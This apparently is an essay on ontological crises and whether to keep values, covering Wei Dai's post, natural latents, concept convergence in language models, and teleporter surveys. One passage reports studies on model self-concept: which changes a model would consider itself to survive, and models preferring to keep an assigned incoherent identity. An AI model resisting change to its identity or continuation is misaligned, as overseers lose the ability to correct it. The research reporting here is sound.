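The anonymous commenter was somewhat comforted that people seem to have a built-in ability to change ontologies, and that those who reach the same ontology by different routes do not seem to diverge much. Eugine_Nier doubted the second point and named LessWrong users who had reached different views of the same political writer.

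Even a well-understood label may have no use in the new model. In the exchange about tulips, which an all-powerful mind might never notice, Dai thought that a machine with limited computing power might create higher-level objects to help it predict, and might give some of them a label roughly equivalent to "living". Vladimir_Nesov added that a mind could detect many other things, so it needs a motive to detect tulips in particular. On this view, the motive is efficient modelling of the world for natural concepts and a value judgment for concepts related to morality, and different AIs will need different concepts. Dai also agreed with Yudkowsky that objective clusters can't directly define a morally relevant concept such as "people". A machine that understood the world very well might therefore have a concept of tulips but no concept that matches what we mean by a person.

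### Which concepts carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when an agent can be certain that its concept has a translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that once you know the variable, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if you can also work out its value from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

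If Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob's variable determines its value, whichever variable he uses. Anything one can learn from either part alone is information the two parts share, and Bob's variable has to contain all such information. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice has a guarantee only if each part alone determines hers.

The main example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far apart are otherwise nearly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, because if its quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains the connection between them, that model still contains the temperature. The theorem tolerates small errors, but it does not show how the agent can find the translation, or whether the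 agent should still care about temperature once it has.

Many valued things probably fail the conditions. A person's face and voice both give evidence of whether that person is in pain, but a stoical person can hide pain in both, and fear can affect both without any pain. In the made-up example, no observation reveals whether a state is "original", so that label has no guarantee. Stuart Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to new situations, drew a similar contrast in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), saying that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, while in an extreme change of ontology it may be really unclear what to do.

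The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that many human values will fit into much more sophisticated ontologies. He thinks they began as rules of thumb, which tend to be messy. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may struggle to keep that view after learning to see every action under uncertainty as a kind of bet. One reader objected that buying groceries is still quite different from gambling. This seems right, because a broader theory of risk doesn't abolish the difference between high stakes and low ones. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler ones that generalise better. This is a kind of translation, but whatever doesn't fit the simpler value may be lost.

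The world can also change in ways that don't involve physics. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems alter the situations for which people defined their values. On this view, "helpfulness" becomes a different concept once the world contains AI-generated misinformation. If so, translating a value once, when a scientific discovery is made, would not be enough.

### Tests on language models

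Researchers can now check whether separately trained networks develop the same concepts. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary of features for four small language models from different families. Each feature is a recurring element of a model's internal activity that researchers can describe in words. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variance in that activity as separate dictionaries did, and descriptions of features carried over between models. The team could also connect a new model without changing the dictionary, which is close to what de Blanc wanted from φ. But they trained the dictionary to align the models, and they compared the quality of descriptions only for features that already had a clear description.

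Other results suggest caution about the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that increasingly capable models converge on one representation of the world. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after a correction for chance, larger models increasingly agree on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. A utility function needs something like distances, because it has to represent how much better one state is than another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score can reflect a shared design rather than shared knowledge. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but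 only one reliably grouped true synonyms.

Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models associate with words. The models resembled each other more than they resembled people. They matched people much better on concrete nouns than on abstract ones, and larger models did not reliably do better. That is a bad sign for translating human values, because words like "fairness" and "dignity" are abstract.

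In a few experiments, researchers have changed a language model's picture of minds or of itself and measured the effect on its stated values or choices. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found a direction in the internal activity of three small models that corresponds to agreeing that they are conscious. When the researchers strengthened it, the average degree of mind the models attributed to themselves rose from 2.17 to 7.04 on a ten-point scale. For animals it rose from 4.04 to 7.54, while for humans it hardly changed. The models' answers to survey questions about values also moved closer to those of the American public. This fits Dai's view that values take as input a picture of who has a mind. It is weaker evidence about ontological crises, because the researchers altered the models' internal activity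 directly instead of teaching them a more accurate theory. The direction also overlaps with the one for attributing minds in general, which could explain the result for animals.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on the dispute about continuity. It trains a model to use "I" to mean its weights (the numbers it learned in training), a single running instance, its whole family of models, a goal, or a preference, and examines whether its behaviour changes. Each meaning implies a different answer about which changes the model would survive. For instance, a model that identifies with its family should consider itself intact after a change to any one member.

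*incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes models that received a self-contradictory identity in their instructions and then had the chance to switch to a coherent one. Some preferred to keep the identity they had, although Yudkowsky expected a confused agent to want to resolve its confusion. This preference was weaker but still present in the more capable models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The result shows that a system can keep a muddled self-conception without translating it or giving it up. But the models were following a prompt and had not discovered anything about themselves, so the result may not extend to an agent whose own model of the world has changed.

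## The advice to keep every value for now

Dai ends "Beware Selective Nihilism" by suggesting that people keep all of their "(potential/apparent) values" until they have a better idea of how to deal with ontological crises in general. He reasons that someone may wrongly talk themselves into discarding a value, and that the error "may be unrecoverable once we've lived with it long enough."

The advice applies only until somebody works out how to handle ontological crises. It doesn't imply that any particular value is genuine, and it doesn't reject nihilism, so a person could follow it while thinking it quite likely that nothing matters.

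The philosopher Guy Kahane points out in *If Nothing Matters* that if nothing matters, then it isn't bad that nothing matters, and nobody has a reason to despair, become indifferent or carry on as before. So if nihilism is true, a person who keeps their values loses nothing that matters. One can infer, though Dai does not say so, that people who are unsure about nihilism can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do, and ask what would be best if something does matter.

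Kahane distinguishes the truth of nihilism from belief in it. He thinks people who came to believe that nothing matters would be unlikely to go on caring about the same things, because what people care about is closely tied to what they believe to be good or bad. Several philosophers have assumed that such people would care about the same things as before. If Kahane is right, someone who decides that one of their values is a mistake may gradually stop caring about it, which would make the decision hard to undo.

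### What counts as an apparent value

Dai thinks that people "natively" value physical continuity, since a typical person would be reluctant to step into a teleporter that destroys the body. The commenter hairyfigment doubted this, because the writers of the original *Star Trek* put in a teleporter without hesitation, and teleportation causes no alarm in *Harry Potter* or *Dungeons & Dragons*. Hairyfigment suggested that people may care about causal continuity, and that physical continuity only seemed important because of a false understanding of physics. Hairyfigment compared this to someone who knows a little biology, decides to value unique sets of human DNA, and later concludes that there aren't any.

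In the post's highest-voted comment, Carl Shulman said he thought viewers see the *Star Trek* teleporter as instant movement, like going through a wormhole, rather than as destroying one body and building another. He thought they would react very differently if it slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy in a vat at the destination. Dai also thought that most viewers never consider how the machine works. He added that souls exist in *Harry Potter* and *Dungeons & Dragons*, so a character there can be calm about teleporting for reasons that don't apply to us.

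Two other commenters had also watched *Star Trek* but had opposite reactions to teleporting. MugaSofer felt no distaste for it, and thought the programme had either prevented the distaste or removed it at a very young age by teaching viewers to expect to reappear. Elithrion called this reaction atypical. Teleporters in fiction had never bothered Elithrion, mostly because they didn't seem destructive, but Elithrion felt a "visceral aversion" to personally going through a destructive one.

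MugaSofer's story could support either side. It may show that physical continuity was never a basic value, since a television series was enough to override it. Or it may show that a television series can make a child lose a basic value without noticing, which is the kind of loss that worries Dai.

MugaSofer also suggested that the reluctance to use the teleporter might rest on a conclusion people once reached and never checked. They may have reasoned that being destroyed means dying and the teleporter would destroy them, so they would die. In that case, they value staying alive and believe that it requires physical continuity, so they can correct the belief without discarding a value. Dai put "potential/apparent" in brackets, which suggests that he would keep doubtful cases like this one until people can tell whether they are values or beliefs.

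Dai is writing about what to do in an ontological crisis, so the more sensible reading of the advice is that people should not discard a value merely because it has no clear place in their new model of the world. Taken literally, "all" would also cover values that people have good moral reasons to give up, such as a sense of honour that demands revenge.

### Surveys of philosophers and the public

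Philosophers disagree about the teleporter too. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed. One question was about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. Of those who answered, 40.1 per cent (631) accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies, 35.2 per cent (555) towards the view that the traveller survives, and 24.8 per cent (390) gave some other answer.

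In the same survey, 705 philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity. So at least 150 of them did not say that the traveller survives, even though the person on Mars has all of the traveller's memories and character. Some may think that psychological continuity must have its normal cause, a living brain. But the numbers fit Dai's suggestion that people can value more than one kind of continuity.

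Studies of public opinion have mostly used other cases. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked 1,525 people about imaginary accidents that split one person into two. The two successors kept different amounts of the original's memories, psychology, body, relationships and possessions. Participants divided compensation money between the successors or settled an inheritance claim, and then said who the original person was. Most judged mainly by memory, personality and psychology, but gave some weight to the body and relationships.

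Many participants identified the original with both successors at once. Weaver and Turri also found that people consistently judged one person to be in two places at the same time. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that the teleporter can leave "two originals", but it conflicts with the usual logic of identity, in which two things identical to a third are identical to each other.

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* discusses cases in which surgeons move a brain into a new body. It describes an earlier study in which people rated survival on a scale from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.95 when the person's psychology stayed intact and 4.09 when it did not. The paper's own first experiment had 733 participants after the researchers excluded 784 others for failing to follow instructions. The paper concludes that people have a very minimal account of what it takes to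 survive.

These results make it plausible that physical continuity is an apparent value for many people, but they don't establish that a typical person has it. Splitting a person or transplanting a brain differs from destroying a body and building another. Most of the questions were also about who survives, which is not quite what Dai was discussing. The commenter loup-vaillant, for example, had concluded that the teleporter was safe but still felt uneasy about it.

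### Whether a discarded value can come back

Dai doesn't explain how an error about values becomes unrecoverable. Presumably the feeling behind the value fades, and nothing is left to make the person regret its absence. Yudkowsky is more optimistic in his Arbital article. He thinks it is perhaps lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code. Someone half persuaded by an argument to stop valuing warmth still has the feeling and has only adopted its absence as an ideal. Opposing arguments can still move them, and they may "just snap out" of it.

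Comments under Dai's post offer some support for this advice, because they suggest that feelings don't always follow a person's theories. Loup-vaillant remained uneasy despite an argument against that unease. Another commenter, atucker, had supported abortion and then found it very upsetting, for reasons mostly unrelated to the earlier justifications.

But Yudkowsky's point applies to someone who has recently changed their mind, while Dai is worried about people who have lived with the change for a long time. MugaSofer's distaste for teleporting, if it ever existed, has not come back. Yudkowsky's point also doesn't cover children who grow up without the value, or an AI that can modify itself. Nor does it help someone who has already acted. If teleporting to Mars kills the traveller, someone who dismissed the fear and stepped in can't change their mind afterwards.

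Discarding one value may also lead a person to discard others. Hidalgo, in *You Survive Teletransportation*, argues that teleporting does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, so anyone who survives everyday life would survive the teleporter. He adds that the argument may also show that we have little self-interested reason to care about surviving at all. A person who wanted only to overcome a fear of teleporters might not have expected to give up their self-interested concern for survival too.

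### When keeping a value costs too much

Keeping a value also has disadvantages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a value matters, and that dropping it would mean a loss of 100 if it does. The expected loss from dropping it is 0.2 × 100 = 20. It is therefore better to keep the value if keeping it means a loss of 5 whether or not it matters, but better to drop it if that loss is 30.

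This treats the choice as final, but Dai recommends keeping values only until people understand the problem better. Suppose the person loses 10 of the 30 while waiting, and researchers then find out whether the value matters. If it does, the person keeps it and loses the other 20; otherwise, they drop it and lose nothing more. The expected loss from waiting is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, which is less than the 20 from dropping the value immediately, so waiting can be right even when keeping the value permanently would be wrong.

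If the researchers find nothing, the person has lost 10 and faces the same choice. Dropping the value at that point has an expected loss of 20, and keeping it means losing the remaining 20, so the total is 30 either way. *Option value an introductory guide* uses the term "quasi-option value" for what one gains by learning something new while delaying an irreversible decision. Here it is 16, the difference in expected loss between waiting with an answer and waiting without one. With these numbers, waiting is better than dropping the value immediately only if the chance of getting an answer is above 62.5 per cent. Dai's advice therefore depends on how likely people are to make progress on ontological crises, which he does not estimate.

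The calculation also assumes that one can measure the loss from dropping a value and the drawbacks of keeping it on the same scale, which is hard when the question is whether that value counts at all. Without some limit on the possible loss, a person could justify keeping any value by claiming that it might be enormously important.

Keeping a value can be as irreversible as dropping it. Someone might refuse cryonics because they think the revived person would not be physically continuous with them. If physical continuity turns out not to matter, they may have given up a second life, and they can't reconsider once they have died and decayed.

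This doesn't mean they should have discarded the value. Someone who values physical and psychological continuity separately has little reason to prefer burial, which preserves neither. Freezing at least preserves the body, although reviving the person from a scan would not. Refusing makes sense only if physical continuity is a strict requirement, so that nothing else about the revived person matters without it. Dai asks people to keep their values, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each one while they are in doubt. A person could keep physical continuity as one consideration among several and still sign up to be frozen.

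### Re-examining a value

Atucker proposed another approach, which is to ask what you valued about physical continuity and what caused you to think you valued it. If you still want to keep the value after thinking this through, you keep it. Atucker called this "probably more dangerous" than working out which things in the new model you would have given the old label.

Atucker suggested that one reason to care whether somebody is the same person is that what you do with them now should make a difference to them later. It would be frustrating to make lunch plans with someone and find that the plans had no effect on their later behaviour or memory. The person who walks out of a teleporter would remember the plans, so this reason doesn't count against using the machine. It leads to something like Yudkowsky's causal continuity.

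The commenter torekp liked the more dangerous approach. Torekp wrote that there are many good occasions to rethink your values, and that one of them is when something you valued seems to "dissolve into murk".

The danger is probably that people are good at inventing reasons for what they feel. The lunch plans explain why continuity is useful, but someone who dreads the scanner is unlikely to be thinking about missed appointments. If they accept that explanation because it's the only one they can articulate, they may discard whatever it leaves out. Still, Dai's advice allows people to examine their values as long as they don't discard them. A cautious person could do what atucker suggests and treat the result as a hypothesis.

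### Dai's later writing

Dai gave similar advice about AI in *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). Metaethics is the study of what values and morality are. The title adapts a rule from cryptography, "don't roll your own crypto", which Dai learned as an intern at a large software company. Someone in another department had designed a generator of numbers that were meant to be unpredictable for a product, and Dai's boss asked him to break it. He quickly found an attack, despite having no experience with that kind of code-breaking. Cryptographers learn from such cases how easy it is to be overconfident. Philosophers rarely get such a clear refutation, because someone willing to accept strange consequences can always keep their theory.

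In a footnote, Dai asks people not to be so confident in a metaethical idea that they would build highly consequential systems that depend on it. He isn't telling them to stop thinking up new ones. In the discussion, he gives the example that if there are objective moral truths, aligning an AI with human values would be pointless, and its designers should make it able to find and follow those truths. But designing it that way would be disastrous if there are no such truths. Dai doesn't mention his 2012 advice in the post, but in both he allows people to question their values freely and warns them against acting on the answer too soon.

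One reader asked what people could do other than devise their own metaethics, since philosophy has no agreed theory. Dai suggested designing AI safety schemes whose outcomes would be acceptable under every plausible metaethical view, or working on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, in the hope of a breakthrough that everyone could accept. If neither is feasible, he said, researchers should tell the public and decision-makers so and support a pause in AI development. Another reader observed that people are overconfident about their untutored intuitions at least as often as about strange theories. That warning also applies to apparent values, because someone who keeps a value out of caution can become sure of it.

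In a discussion with Richard Ngo, Dai described the goal as preserving "normative option value", meaning that people should conserve their resources and keep their options open so that they can act well once they learn what that requires. He thinks careful philosophy has mainly shown how far people are from knowing what to value or how to decide. Ngo was less sure that more philosophy would help. He pointed out that intellectuals have often been the keenest believers in detailed value systems such as communism. He would rely more on rules that seem robustly good, such as not killing people, even when nobody can fully explain why they work. Dai replied that careful reasoning is different from most of what people have called philosophy, but conceded that a little philosophical thinking may do more harm than none.

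Ngo's position on the narrower question of discarding values is closer to Dai's than the argument suggests. A person who follows "don't kill people" without a complete justification will not drop it just because physics doesn't describe the world in terms of people.

In forum comments up to 2026, Dai has argued for pausing AI development now. He expects AI to improve more slowly at philosophy than at science or at persuading people, because philosophy offers little of the quick feedback that training relies on. AI systems might then convince people of bad ideas about values faster than anyone could correct those ideas. Someone he was debating thought a pause would do perhaps ten times as much good later, when AI could help with the problems. Dai answered that an early pause would make a later one easier, and that people could use the time to work on metaphilosophy. He conceded that if the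 world is willing to pause only once, and briefly, it is unclear when that should be.
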